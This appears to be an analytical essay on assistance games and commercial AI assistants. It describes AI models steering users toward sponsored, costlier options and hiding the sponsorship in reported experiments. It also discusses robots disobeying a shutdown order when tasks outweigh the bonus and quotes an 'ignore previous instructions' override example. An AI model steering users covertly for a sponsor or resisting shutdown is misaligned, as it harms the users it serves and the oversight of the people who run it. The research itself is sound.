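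The proposal is partly compatible with assistance games. Russell's second principle is that the robot is uncertain about what a person wants, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant still has to learn each user's preferences. The robot could learn them through an assistance game, while norms limit how it may act on them. A defender of assistance games could even include the norms in θ, arguing that people prefer assistants to follow them. The robot might then behave in the same way, except that it would drop a norm whenever the person stopped caring about it.

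Norms can also conflict, and Spizzirri observes that "be helpful and harmless" names a conflict without resolving it. Norms can also be unjust, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. If Alice's whole community believes that women shouldn't study, an assistant that follows local norms will serve her no better than one that follows her adapted preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone affected should negotiate the norms, and that the results should be justifiable to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. This would protect Alice, but only if somebody can say which objections are reasonable, which takes the same kind of outside judgement that idealised preferences need.

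The standard argument for combining preferences in systems that affect many people is another result of Harsanyi's. If the AI and all the people maximise expected utility, the people share the same beliefs, and the AI prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem doesn't apply to people with preferential gaps, who have no utility function to add up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that any developer who could build an AI that impartially served humanity's combined preferences would have an incentive to build it. They think it more realistic for self-interested parties to agree on limits for many different systems, though they say this will require political institutions as well as technical work.

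## Evidence on whose interests an assistant serves

Even if satisfying Alice's preferences is the right goal, somebody has to give the robot that goal. In an assistance game, the designer always does so and then plays no further part. A real assistant comes from a company that has to make money. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues justified leaving the company out by arguing that misalignment in AI arises "entirely from the information asymmetry" between principal and agent.

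### Mechanics and machines

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates work and an agent is whoever does it. Principal–agent theory assumes that the two want different things, and that the agent knows something the principal doesn't, such as how difficult the job is. The principal has to design a form of payment that brings their interests closer together, but in general no payment aligns them perfectly.

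*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a repair shop that pays its mechanics for each completed repair. The shop can count repairs but can't easily check a diagnosis, so the mechanics have a reason to recommend repairs that customers don't need.

A robot mechanic has no wages to maximise, so the 2016 claim is fair as a description of the machine. But the example also involves a shop and a customer. If the shop profits from unnecessary repairs, it can program the robot to recommend them, and the customer would be no better off even though the robot has no interests of its own.

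Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield hold that an AI agent and its designer in principle share a goal that the designer sets. But in the off-switch paper, the robot shares the payoff of a human who can be a customer the designer has never met. The two accounts describe the same robot only if the designer and the customer want the same thing.

### User, deployer and developer

The human in an assistance game has the preferences, provides the evidence about them, receives the payoff and can stop the robot. With a commercial assistant, different parties hold these roles. When Alice books a room through a travel site's chatbot, she is the user. The site deploys the chatbot, writes its standing instructions and may earn a commission on her booking. The developer trained the language model and decided how it should weigh the site's instructions against hers. Alice can close the chat, but only the site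 can change its standing instructions, and only the developer can retrain the model.

### What a commission changes

A company's interests could enter the off-switch paper's model through the designer, who builds a robot for unknown customers. Russell and his co-authors judge each design by its average value to those customers, but a designer who earned commissions might judge it differently.

Suppose the Garden Hotel is worth 20 to Alice after she has paid for it, and the Grand is worth 14. The travel site earns a commission of 10 if she books the Grand and nothing if she books the Garden. The site programs its robot to maximise:

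Alice's value + k × commission

Here k is the weight the site gives to its own income. At k = 0, the robot shares Alice's payoff and recommends the Garden. The Grand scores 14 + 10k, so once k exceeds 0.6, the robot recommends the Grand instead. Alice then loses 6 and the site gains 10.

Alice's veto doesn't help her. If the robot proposes the Grand and she can only accept or refuse, she accepts, because 14 is better than no hotel. The off switch protects her from bookings that are worse than nothing, but not from the worse of two acceptable ones.

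A large enough commission also gives the robot a reason not to ask Alice. In the original hotel example, asking was worth 18 and booking without asking was worth 10. If the site earns a commission of C on any booking, with k = 1, booking without asking is worth 10 + C. Asking is worth 18 + 0.6C, because Alice agrees only 60% of the time. The robot stops asking once C exceeds 20. For the more confident robot, which values the booking at between −10 and 90, the limit is 5. In each case, the limit is the average loss on the bookings that Alice would refuse. Alice makes no mistakes here and the robot's beliefs are correct, so the incentive to defer disappears only because their payoffs differ.

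The site can get a similar result without changing the robot's payoff, by giving it an optimistic prior. In Neth's example of a bad prior, the robot booked without asking Alice when it should have asked. A site that earns a commission on every booking would profit from that error, since Alice, with her 5% error rate, would have agreed to only 59% of the bookings. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the site had chosen the prior on purpose or had done poor market research.

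In the standard game, the robot is uncertain about Alice's reward. With a commercial assistant, Alice is also uncertain about the robot's reward, because she can't see k.

### OpenAI's chain of command

Some developers publish rules on whose instructions prevail. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks them in this order:

1. **Root rules**, which nobody can override. Most of them are prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophic risks.
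2. **System rules**, which only OpenAI can set.
3. **Developer instructions**, from the business that builds a product on the model. This is the travel site in Alice's case.
4. **User instructions.**
5. **Guidelines**, which are defaults that a business or a user can override, even by implication.

Alice therefore ranks below the travel site. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop called Acme tells its assistant not to mention other shops and to steer customers back to Acme's products. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the approved response is to decline and offer to describe similar Acme products. OpenAI acknowledges that a user's goals may not match those of the business, a possibility that a common payoff excludes.

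The rules are stricter about OpenAI's own revenue. The assistant must not pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI or any other provider of language models. If someone who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan for light use, the assistant should point out that the free plan may be enough. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that OpenAI intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue.

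But this ban doesn't obviously cover a travel site's commission. The assistant may pursue any goal that follows from the instructions it has to obey, and those instructions could include a request to put sponsored hotels first.

OpenAI gives businesses this latitude partly because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will be less competitive. That works only if users can tell when a product is serving someone else's interests. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22% of shoppers who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. People also found shopping by chatbot more satisfying than using the search engine, so the chatbot might well have gained customers in a competitive market.

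The chain of command also departs from Russell's first principle, that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal and doesn't want its models to pursue it on their own initiative. It argues that if models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, OpenAI would in effect be settling moral questions for everyone. It also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the rules, so the rules are better evidence of what the company intends than of how its models will behave with Alice.

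### Advertising and purchases

Assistants are already subject to commercial influence. OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, a way to buy products inside ChatGPT, in September 2025 and announced tests of advertising there in February 2026 (*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, 2026). Perplexity, an AI search company, has a purchasing feature called Instant Buy. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 23% of American consumers made a purchase with AI assistance in December 2025, and note that major companies had earlier called advertising in chat a "last resort".

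An assistant that makes purchases can steer Alice more than a page of search results can, because she may never see the options it passed over.

According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft both state that sponsored content should stay separate from an assistant's answers and not influence them. If they keep to this, k is zero for the answer, and the advertisement beside it is more like a billboard. Some are unwilling to rely on such statements. In 2026, US senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) asks whether payments from a political party, or the views of a model's owners, could also slant its answers on politics.

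Researchers who design systems for placing advertisements inside answers have to specify whose interests count. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) defines social welfare as the sum of the advertisers' and the platform's utilities. This leaves out the user's utility, although the design also tries to place advertisements where they disrupt the conversation less. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) instead adds the advertiser's value to the user's satisfaction, so an advertisement pushy enough to annoy the user can lower the total. Even then, a large gain for an advertiser can outweigh a smaller loss for the user, as it would if the Grand gained 10 and Alice lost 6.

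### Experiments on sponsored recommendations

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what language models do when a company's interests conflict with a user's. They told each of 23 models that it worked for a flight-booking company and suggested, without insisting, that it favour certain airlines. A user then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

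In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, often without disclosing the sponsorship:

| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored alternative without disclosing the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
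| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

(The last column counts only the conversations in which the model mentioned a sponsored flight.)

Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely of these models to recommend the more expensive flight, yet it almost never disclosed a sponsorship. It had less bias to disclose, since it described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one at most 4% of the time, compared with more than 90% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights from any model, so checking answers for accuracy wouldn't have revealed the steering.

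Wu and colleagues also varied the commission between 1% and 20% and told the models how much money the user had. They analysed the results with a formula much like the one for Alice's hotels, with one weight on the user's benefit and another on the company's. Most models responded to the user's benefit, but they responded less consistently to the size of the commission. Few therefore seemed to be trading the user's interests against the company's income at a steady rate. Many tended to follow the suggestion in their instructions, whatever the commission. Another possible explanation, which Wu and colleagues raise, is that models that already recommended the sponsored flight almost every time had little room to react to a higher commission.

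Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest worked in many cases, but it backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which then often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A request from the user may work better. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models and found that adding a request of about two dozen words to the user's message removed the effect of sponsorship in all of them, except when the sponsored product was itself harmful. In the original tests, GPT-5.1 recommended a predatory lender 71% of the time.

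This defence works only if Alice suspects she needs it. Someone in a real assistance game has no reason to take precautions against their own assistant.

The experiments show how models behave when a company asks them to favour a sponsor, but not how many companies make such requests. The models also differed so much that the results are a poor guide to how later models will behave, and Wu and colleagues recommend testing each new model before it carries advertising.

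### Users who intend harm or misstate what they want

In a two-player assistance game, harm to other people counts only if the user cares about it, so the assistant would help a user who wanted to build a bomb. OpenAI's rules require the assistant to refuse such requests whatever the user or the business says. This is a deliberate departure from the common payoff, and few people would object to it. Both this rule and the one that puts the travel site above Alice make the assistant serve someone besides the user, so restoring a strict common payoff would remove both.

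Users can also try to gain at a company's expense. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for $1, and the approved answer is to refuse.

When Alice and the robot share a payoff, she has no reason to mislead it about what she wants, because a robot with false beliefs would serve her less well. She may have a reason to mislead it if it also weighs other interests against hers. The models that Wu and colleagues tested recommended the more expensive flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. A rich traveller who knew this could expect better advice by pretending to be poor. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) show in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that people can also gain by misrepresenting their preferences to a robot that serves several humans.

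### Can law and norms fill the gap?

Defenders of assistance games can reply that the framework specifies what to build, not whether companies will want to build it. A robot that maximises commissions isn't playing an assistance game, so its behaviour can't refute a theorem about assistance games. Russell acknowledges in *Human Compatible* that people may misuse AI, and designers are free to ignore his three principles.

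Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give a more constructive answer by comparing a reward function to a contract. Contracts are almost always incomplete, because their writers can't foresee everything, extra detail is expensive, and courts can't verify some relevant facts. Suppose a contract pays someone for each box they carry across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but law and custom in effect add a term to it. The person walks round the vase because they know they might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose the job or feel ashamed.

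A robot with the same contract as its reward function would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on outside norms, as the human worker does. They don't think designers could build in a list of the right norms, since the vase might be sacred, or the boxes might contain urgently needed medical equipment. The robot would have to work out what the surrounding community expects in each case.

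In Alice's case, an implied term might require the chatbot to tell her about the commission. American law already provides some support for this. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive advertising, and Wu and colleagues suggest that an assistant could violate it by concealing sponsorship.

However, the employer only forgot to mention the vase, so the norm helps the robot do what the employer wanted. A travel site that favours the Grand has thought about the commission and wants the result, so a norm against steering would have to be enforced against the designer's wishes. That is difficult when most customers don't notice the steering and, as Salvi and colleagues point out, auditors can't see the system's objectives and logs. Requiring labels might not help much either, since labels and a warning made little difference in the e-book experiment.

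One of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's own suggestions shows how a company's interests can stand in for a user's. When a contract can't cover everything, economists sometimes recommend selling the firm to the agent who runs it, so that the agent bears all the consequences. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask whether a social network should similarly reward its photo-tagging system for the network's size and advertising revenue, as well as for correct tags. This could discourage offensive mistakes, which drive users and advertisers away. But unless the reward also counted users' values for their own sake, the system would serve those values only as far as they affected the company's results.

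### A flaw or a limit of scope?

The theorems leave out the company, which limits their scope. This evidence doesn't contradict them, because they only prove what follows from a common payoff. The 2016 explanation of misalignment is a broader claim, and it is wrong about commercial assistants. If the travel site knew Alice's reward exactly, no information asymmetry would remain, but the site could still send her to the Grand.

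It would also be better at doing so, because a robot that knows exactly what each hotel is worth to Alice can find the one that pays the highest commission among those she would accept. Research on assistance games mostly aims to improve what robots learn about people's preferences, and whether that helps Alice depends on k. The game has no player who could check k on her behalf, so a regulator or an independent auditor with access to the company's systems would have to do it.

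## Which assumptions proponents have relaxed

Since 2018, researchers who build on assistance games have relaxed several assumptions about the person, but they have mostly left the company out of the games. Each new version drops something the 2016 game required but requires something else instead.

### A person who makes mistakes by a known rule

The 2016 paper turned the game into a problem for a single planner. At each step, the planner picks an action for the robot and a complete rule for the human, which lists what she would do under each possible reward θ. With four human actions and four possible rewards, there are 4⁴ = 256 such rules, and with six rewards there are 4,096. The method also assumes she follows the chosen rule perfectly.

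Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that most of this search is unnecessary. The human knows θ, so once the robot's plan is fixed, the planner can work out which action she would pick by calculating how much each is worth to her. In a small cooking game with three possible recipes, this cut the time to find the best plan from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took under 0.2 seconds.

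The same step removes the need to assume that the human is perfectly rational and always picks the most valuable action. The planner can use any known formula that turns the values of her actions into probabilities, such as noisy rationality. But those values have to be correct, including the effect of everything the robot will do later. This doesn't cover a short-sighted driver, because her mistakes are in the values themselves.

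Malik and colleagues then varied the simulated human and the robot's model of her separately, in a game with four recipes. When the robot expected the human to teach it, also expecting her to make mistakes made almost no difference. Averaged over four kinds of human, the pair made the right dish 77% of the time either way. The human's own behaviour mattered far more. Pairs succeeded 94% of the time when the human was rational and taught the robot, compared with 41% when she was error-prone and didn't teach.

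A person teaching a robot can behave in ways that look odd. Suppose Alice wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and both recipes need bread and meat. The robot starts with the meat. Alice prepares tomatoes if she wants soup, but does nothing if she wants a sandwich, because making bread would leave the robot unsure which meal she wants.

A pilot study tested this with 12 people, who cooked with a robot that expected to be taught and with one that didn't. Overall, the difference in success could have been due to chance (p = 0.08), but the first robot did clearly better when there were five recipes, and ten of the 12 participants preferred it. The participants knew which robot was the "student", and each game lasted only two moves. The result is more encouraging than Milli and Dragan's, in which expecting to be taught brought no advantage, but their study was much larger, with 60 people.

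### A person who is still finding out what she likes

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Lawrence Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues dropped the assumption that the human knows her reward. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The human suggests a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and only the human sees what it pays. The robot has to learn from her suggestions while she is learning from the payouts.

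Suppose Alice is trying two new cafés. One serves her a good lunch 80% of the time and the other 40%. She goes back after a good lunch and switches after a bad one. On her own, she ends up at the better café three quarters of the time and has a good lunch 70% of the time. A robot that knows her rule can tell from each café she suggests how the last lunch went. It soon learns which café is better and can take her there every day, so she has a good lunch 80% of the time.

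A more sensible Alice might try each café a few times and then stick with the one that seemed better. She would probably eat better alone, but once she had settled, her suggestions would tell the robot nothing more, and it couldn't correct an unlucky choice. Chan and colleagues found more generally that a person who does better alone isn't always easier to help.

Plott's discovered-preference hypothesis calls for this relaxation. The robot must now know how Alice learns. Alice must also recognise a good lunch when she has one, and how much she enjoys each café can't change as she learns.

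### More goals than anyone can list

Until recently, assistance games had about 20 possible rewards at most. The Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built has more than 10⁴⁰⁰, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at it. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after extensive tuning, the assistant built only 7% of the house.

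AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare plans. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house.

The assistant also needed a model of the human, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight. They had recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them with a human helper. Models that maximised reward, including one that was approximately noisily rational, predicted real players badly and built much too fast. They finished at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted individual moves well but built too slowly, finishing about 41%. The most useful models combined imitation with some planning ahead, and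 the one chosen for the final assistant finished 75%. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst. So the standard assumption about human error hurt performance here, and a small amount of data was enough to improve on it.

Sixteen people then built a house under each of four conditions: alone, with this assistant, with a baseline assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. They rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the baseline and 4.0 for the expert, and needed significantly fewer actions with it than alone. Several were impressed that it removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare the assistant with a full RLHF system, which they say would be hard to apply to the game.

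The study relaxes assumptions about computation more than assumptions about people. Participants were shown a transparent blueprint of their house in the game, so everyone had a fixed goal and knew exactly what it was.

### Options a person can't rank

The small-improvement argument suggests that some people have no single reward function to learn. Benavoli and colleagues replace the single function with several utility functions that the person doesn't combine into one number.

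Their proof that forced choices make such a person look error-prone works roughly as follows. Suppose one hotel scores 3 points higher than another on quiet and 2 points lower on price. When Alice has to choose, she weighs quiet against price, and the weight she gives quiet varies from day to day around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She picks the quieter hotel whenever that weight is above 0.4, which is about 84% of the time. A robot that assumes a single utility would interpret the other 16% of her choices as mistakes. She would always pick a hotel that was better on both counts, so the apparent errors occur only when there is a trade-off.

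In the new version, Alice can answer that she can't choose. The robot learns several utility functions from her answers and counts one option as better than another only if it is better according to all of them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if Alice is rational in this sense and the robot is uncertain, no alternative is better than deferring to her.

This guarantee is weaker than the original because, although deferring is never the worse option, acting without asking may not be worse either. If the robot knows that a booking would gain Alice 3 on quiet and lose her 2 on price, neither booking nor asking is better on both counts. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot then stays undecided and takes no action. This adds an important assumption about how designers will build the robot, since one that acted whenever it was undecided would satisfy the theorem and never ask.

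They also drop the assumption that enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. If a robot gets a large fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown order, it may still disobey when it has enough tasks left to finish, because the value of the tasks adds up and the bonus doesn't. They therefore rank obedience strictly above the task, so that no amount of work outweighs it. This suits a clear order like "shut down" but works badly for vaguer rules. A robot that ranked "do not kill" this way could never drive a car to fetch coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone.

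### Two learners with no agreed strategy

To play the best pair of policies in the 2016 game, the human and robot would have to agree on it in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study what happens when the two haven't agreed on anything and have to learn by playing many rounds together. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the robot sees only her action and responds, and both get the same reward.

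One paper gives a learning method for each player and proves that the two methods eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The players can fall short of that level while they learn, and halving the shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if they start with a shared code that lets one of them, Alice, announce a change of plan.

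The 63% figure comes from a well-known problem about covering as much as possible with a limited number of choices. Suppose Alice can raise one finger or two, and the assistant learns one dish to bring for each signal. She has six equally common moods. Soup suits moods 1 to 3, curry suits 4 to 6, and pasta suits 2 to 5. Soup and curry together cover every mood. An assistant that always picks the dish that adds the most moods starts with pasta, and either of the other dishes then adds only one more, for five out of six. With k signals, each such pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible coverage, so k picks cover more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best k dishes would.

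Checking every combination would find the best one, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee more than 63% in every game, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard has fast randomised solutions. This limit applies to the hardest games, and efficient methods should do better in many ordinary ones.

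These results rely on assumptions that the original game didn't need. The assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas the 2016 robot learns about θ only from what the human does. With a real person, observing the reward probably means asking for a rating each time. Alice also has to follow a prescribed algorithm, which computes a good joint plan from all her past preferences and changes it rarely. But the assistant can use any learner that adapts quickly enough, so the two players no longer have to agree on a strategy.

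Finally, her preferences may change from round to round but must not depend on what the players do. If an adversary could choose each preference after seeing the play so far, then with ten preferences and nine signals the players would earn at most 0.5 per round on average, while the best fixed pair would have earned at least 0.9. The players would therefore earn at most about 56% of what the best pair would, less than the guaranteed 63%. Real preferences aren't chosen to defeat the players, but the proof shows that the guarantee can fail when preferences aren't fixed in advance.

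### Reasoning in real time

Even with faster algorithms, working out the best plan during a conversation or a shared task is usually too slow. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of games in which a short calculation is enough, because a single human action can fully reveal the goal.

In their example, Alice wants one of two block structures, one of them an L. Two blocks are already stacked, and she places the third before the robot places the last. Her block can go on top or at the side for the L, but it has to go at the side for the other shape. Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that she wants the L, and reads her moves as if she were building alone. If she puts her block at the side, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the other shape only from 20% to 33%, because the robot expects half of the people who want an L to do the same. The robot then finishes the L, as it also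 does if she puts her block on top. Neither move gets her the other shape, however rational the robot assumes she is.

The remedy is for the human and the robot to reason a few steps about each other. The robot imagines a human who expects it to read her moves in this simple way and who picks the move that will get the best response. Someone who wants the L would then put her block on top, where it can't be misread, so a block at the side must mean the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in this class of games, one round of reasoning beyond the simple reading gives the best possible play if the goals are separable, which roughly means that the two players can independently match each goal to its own telltale action.

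The method can make the robot less accurate if Alice isn't thinking about the robot at all. Suppose she wants the L 80% of the time and then puts her block on either spot at random. The new robot misreads half of those games and builds the wrong shape 40% of the time, whereas the simple robot, which always builds the L, is wrong only 20% of the time. If she does place her block with the robot in mind, the new robot is never wrong. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that the results depend on how Alice behaves, but argue that a robot that responds to her signals at least leaves her in control of the outcome.

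### What each version needs instead

| Version | Assumption dropped | Result | New assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | The human plays perfectly | Much faster planning, with human error allowed | The robot knows the rule behind her errors |
| Assistive bandit | The human knows her reward | The robot can help someone who is still learning | The robot knows how she learns |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | The possible rewards are few | Rated 3.1 out of 5 by real users | Data on typical goals and on how people play |
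| Benavoli and colleagues | The human can rank everything | No alternative beats deferring | She can say so when she can't choose, and an undecided robot does nothing |
| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | The players agree on policies first | At least 63% of the best pair's reward in the long run | The assistant sees rewards, the human follows a set method, and preferences don't react to play |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | There is unlimited time to plan | Best play after a short calculation | Each goal has a telltale action, and she uses it |

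No version in the second column drops all six assumptions. Each keeps most of what the others drop, and some of them may not combine. For example, the speed-up that Malik and colleagues found depends on the human knowing θ, so it isn't available for the Alice who is still trying out cafés.

### The case for starting simple

Defenders of assistance games see this record as normal progress. A simple model isolates one mechanism, such as how uncertainty gives a robot a reason to defer. Its conditions are also explicit, so anyone can change one and see what happens. Carey's sign-error example and Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game both began with a condition stated in the off-switch paper.

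In a 2021 interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as the simplest base case of a wider family, which fits this view. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the 100-round example, has said that Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues never claimed to have solved corrigibility under the conditions Carey describes. Benavoli and colleagues similarly defend their simplifications by comparing them to economic models that clarify what matters without offering a definitive solution. They would next relax the assumption that the human and the robot hold the same beliefs about the world. Their guarantees fail when these beliefs differ, as in Garber and colleagues' games, and they think this case will require a different kind of game theory.

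I find this persuasive as a defence of the research, but less so when someone states the conclusion without the conditions. For example, Russell's remark that the robot will ask first unless it is already certain of the answer depends on Alice being rational.

Critics also reply that some assumptions can't be removed later because the result depends on them. The evidence so far suggests that this is true of some assumptions but not others.

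Proponents have been able to replace the assumption that humans are perfectly rational. Without it, the robot's deference depends on its own confidence and the human's error rate, but the game still works, and AssistanceZero still helped its users. However, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that proponents can't do without some model of how wants lead to actions, and even methods that learn human biases from data need a starting assumption.

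The assumption that the human and the assistant share a payoff seems much harder to relax. While trying to get the standard algorithm to work, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself, which made the training signal less noisy. They warn in a footnote that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

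Another assumption may be that the robot can't influence the reward. The 63% guarantee allows preferences to change, but not in response to the players' actions. The dynamic-reward model allows this too, but someone must then decide which version of a person's preferences counts.

### Probabilities over everything a person might want

Critics also object on practical grounds that the robot is supposed to start with a probability for every possible reward function, and nobody can specify those probabilities for anything as rich as human preferences.

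AssistanceZero shows that designers don't have to write the prior over human goals by hand. Laidlaw and colleagues drew goals from a collection of houses that people had built in Minecraft, and trained a network to predict them. For each of 1,100 locations, the network gives a probability to each of ten block types, so it outputs 11,000 numbers instead of a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This loses some information. If a house is equally likely to be all brick or all wood, the network can give a 50% chance of brick at every point in the wall, but it can't represent that the blocks will match. In practice this may matter little, since the network can revise all its predictions after the human places one brick.

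The objection fails for goals with plenty of examples. It has more force for an assistant meant to serve someone's preferences in general, because no collection of complete human preferences exists. The test houses also came from the same source as the training houses, so the study provides little evidence about a person whose goal is unlike anything in the data.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the approach might extend to chatbots. The possible goals would be a large set of written task descriptions, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task was done. They expect such an assistant to ask more clarifying questions and to have less reason to deceive, since fooling the simulated user wouldn't fool a judge that can see the task. But the judge's verdict would then be the reward, so any mistake the judge makes regularly would become part of the assistant's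 training objective. The simulated user is also a weak point, as Suh and colleagues' role-playing simulator showed, although Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training the user model further on real conversations.
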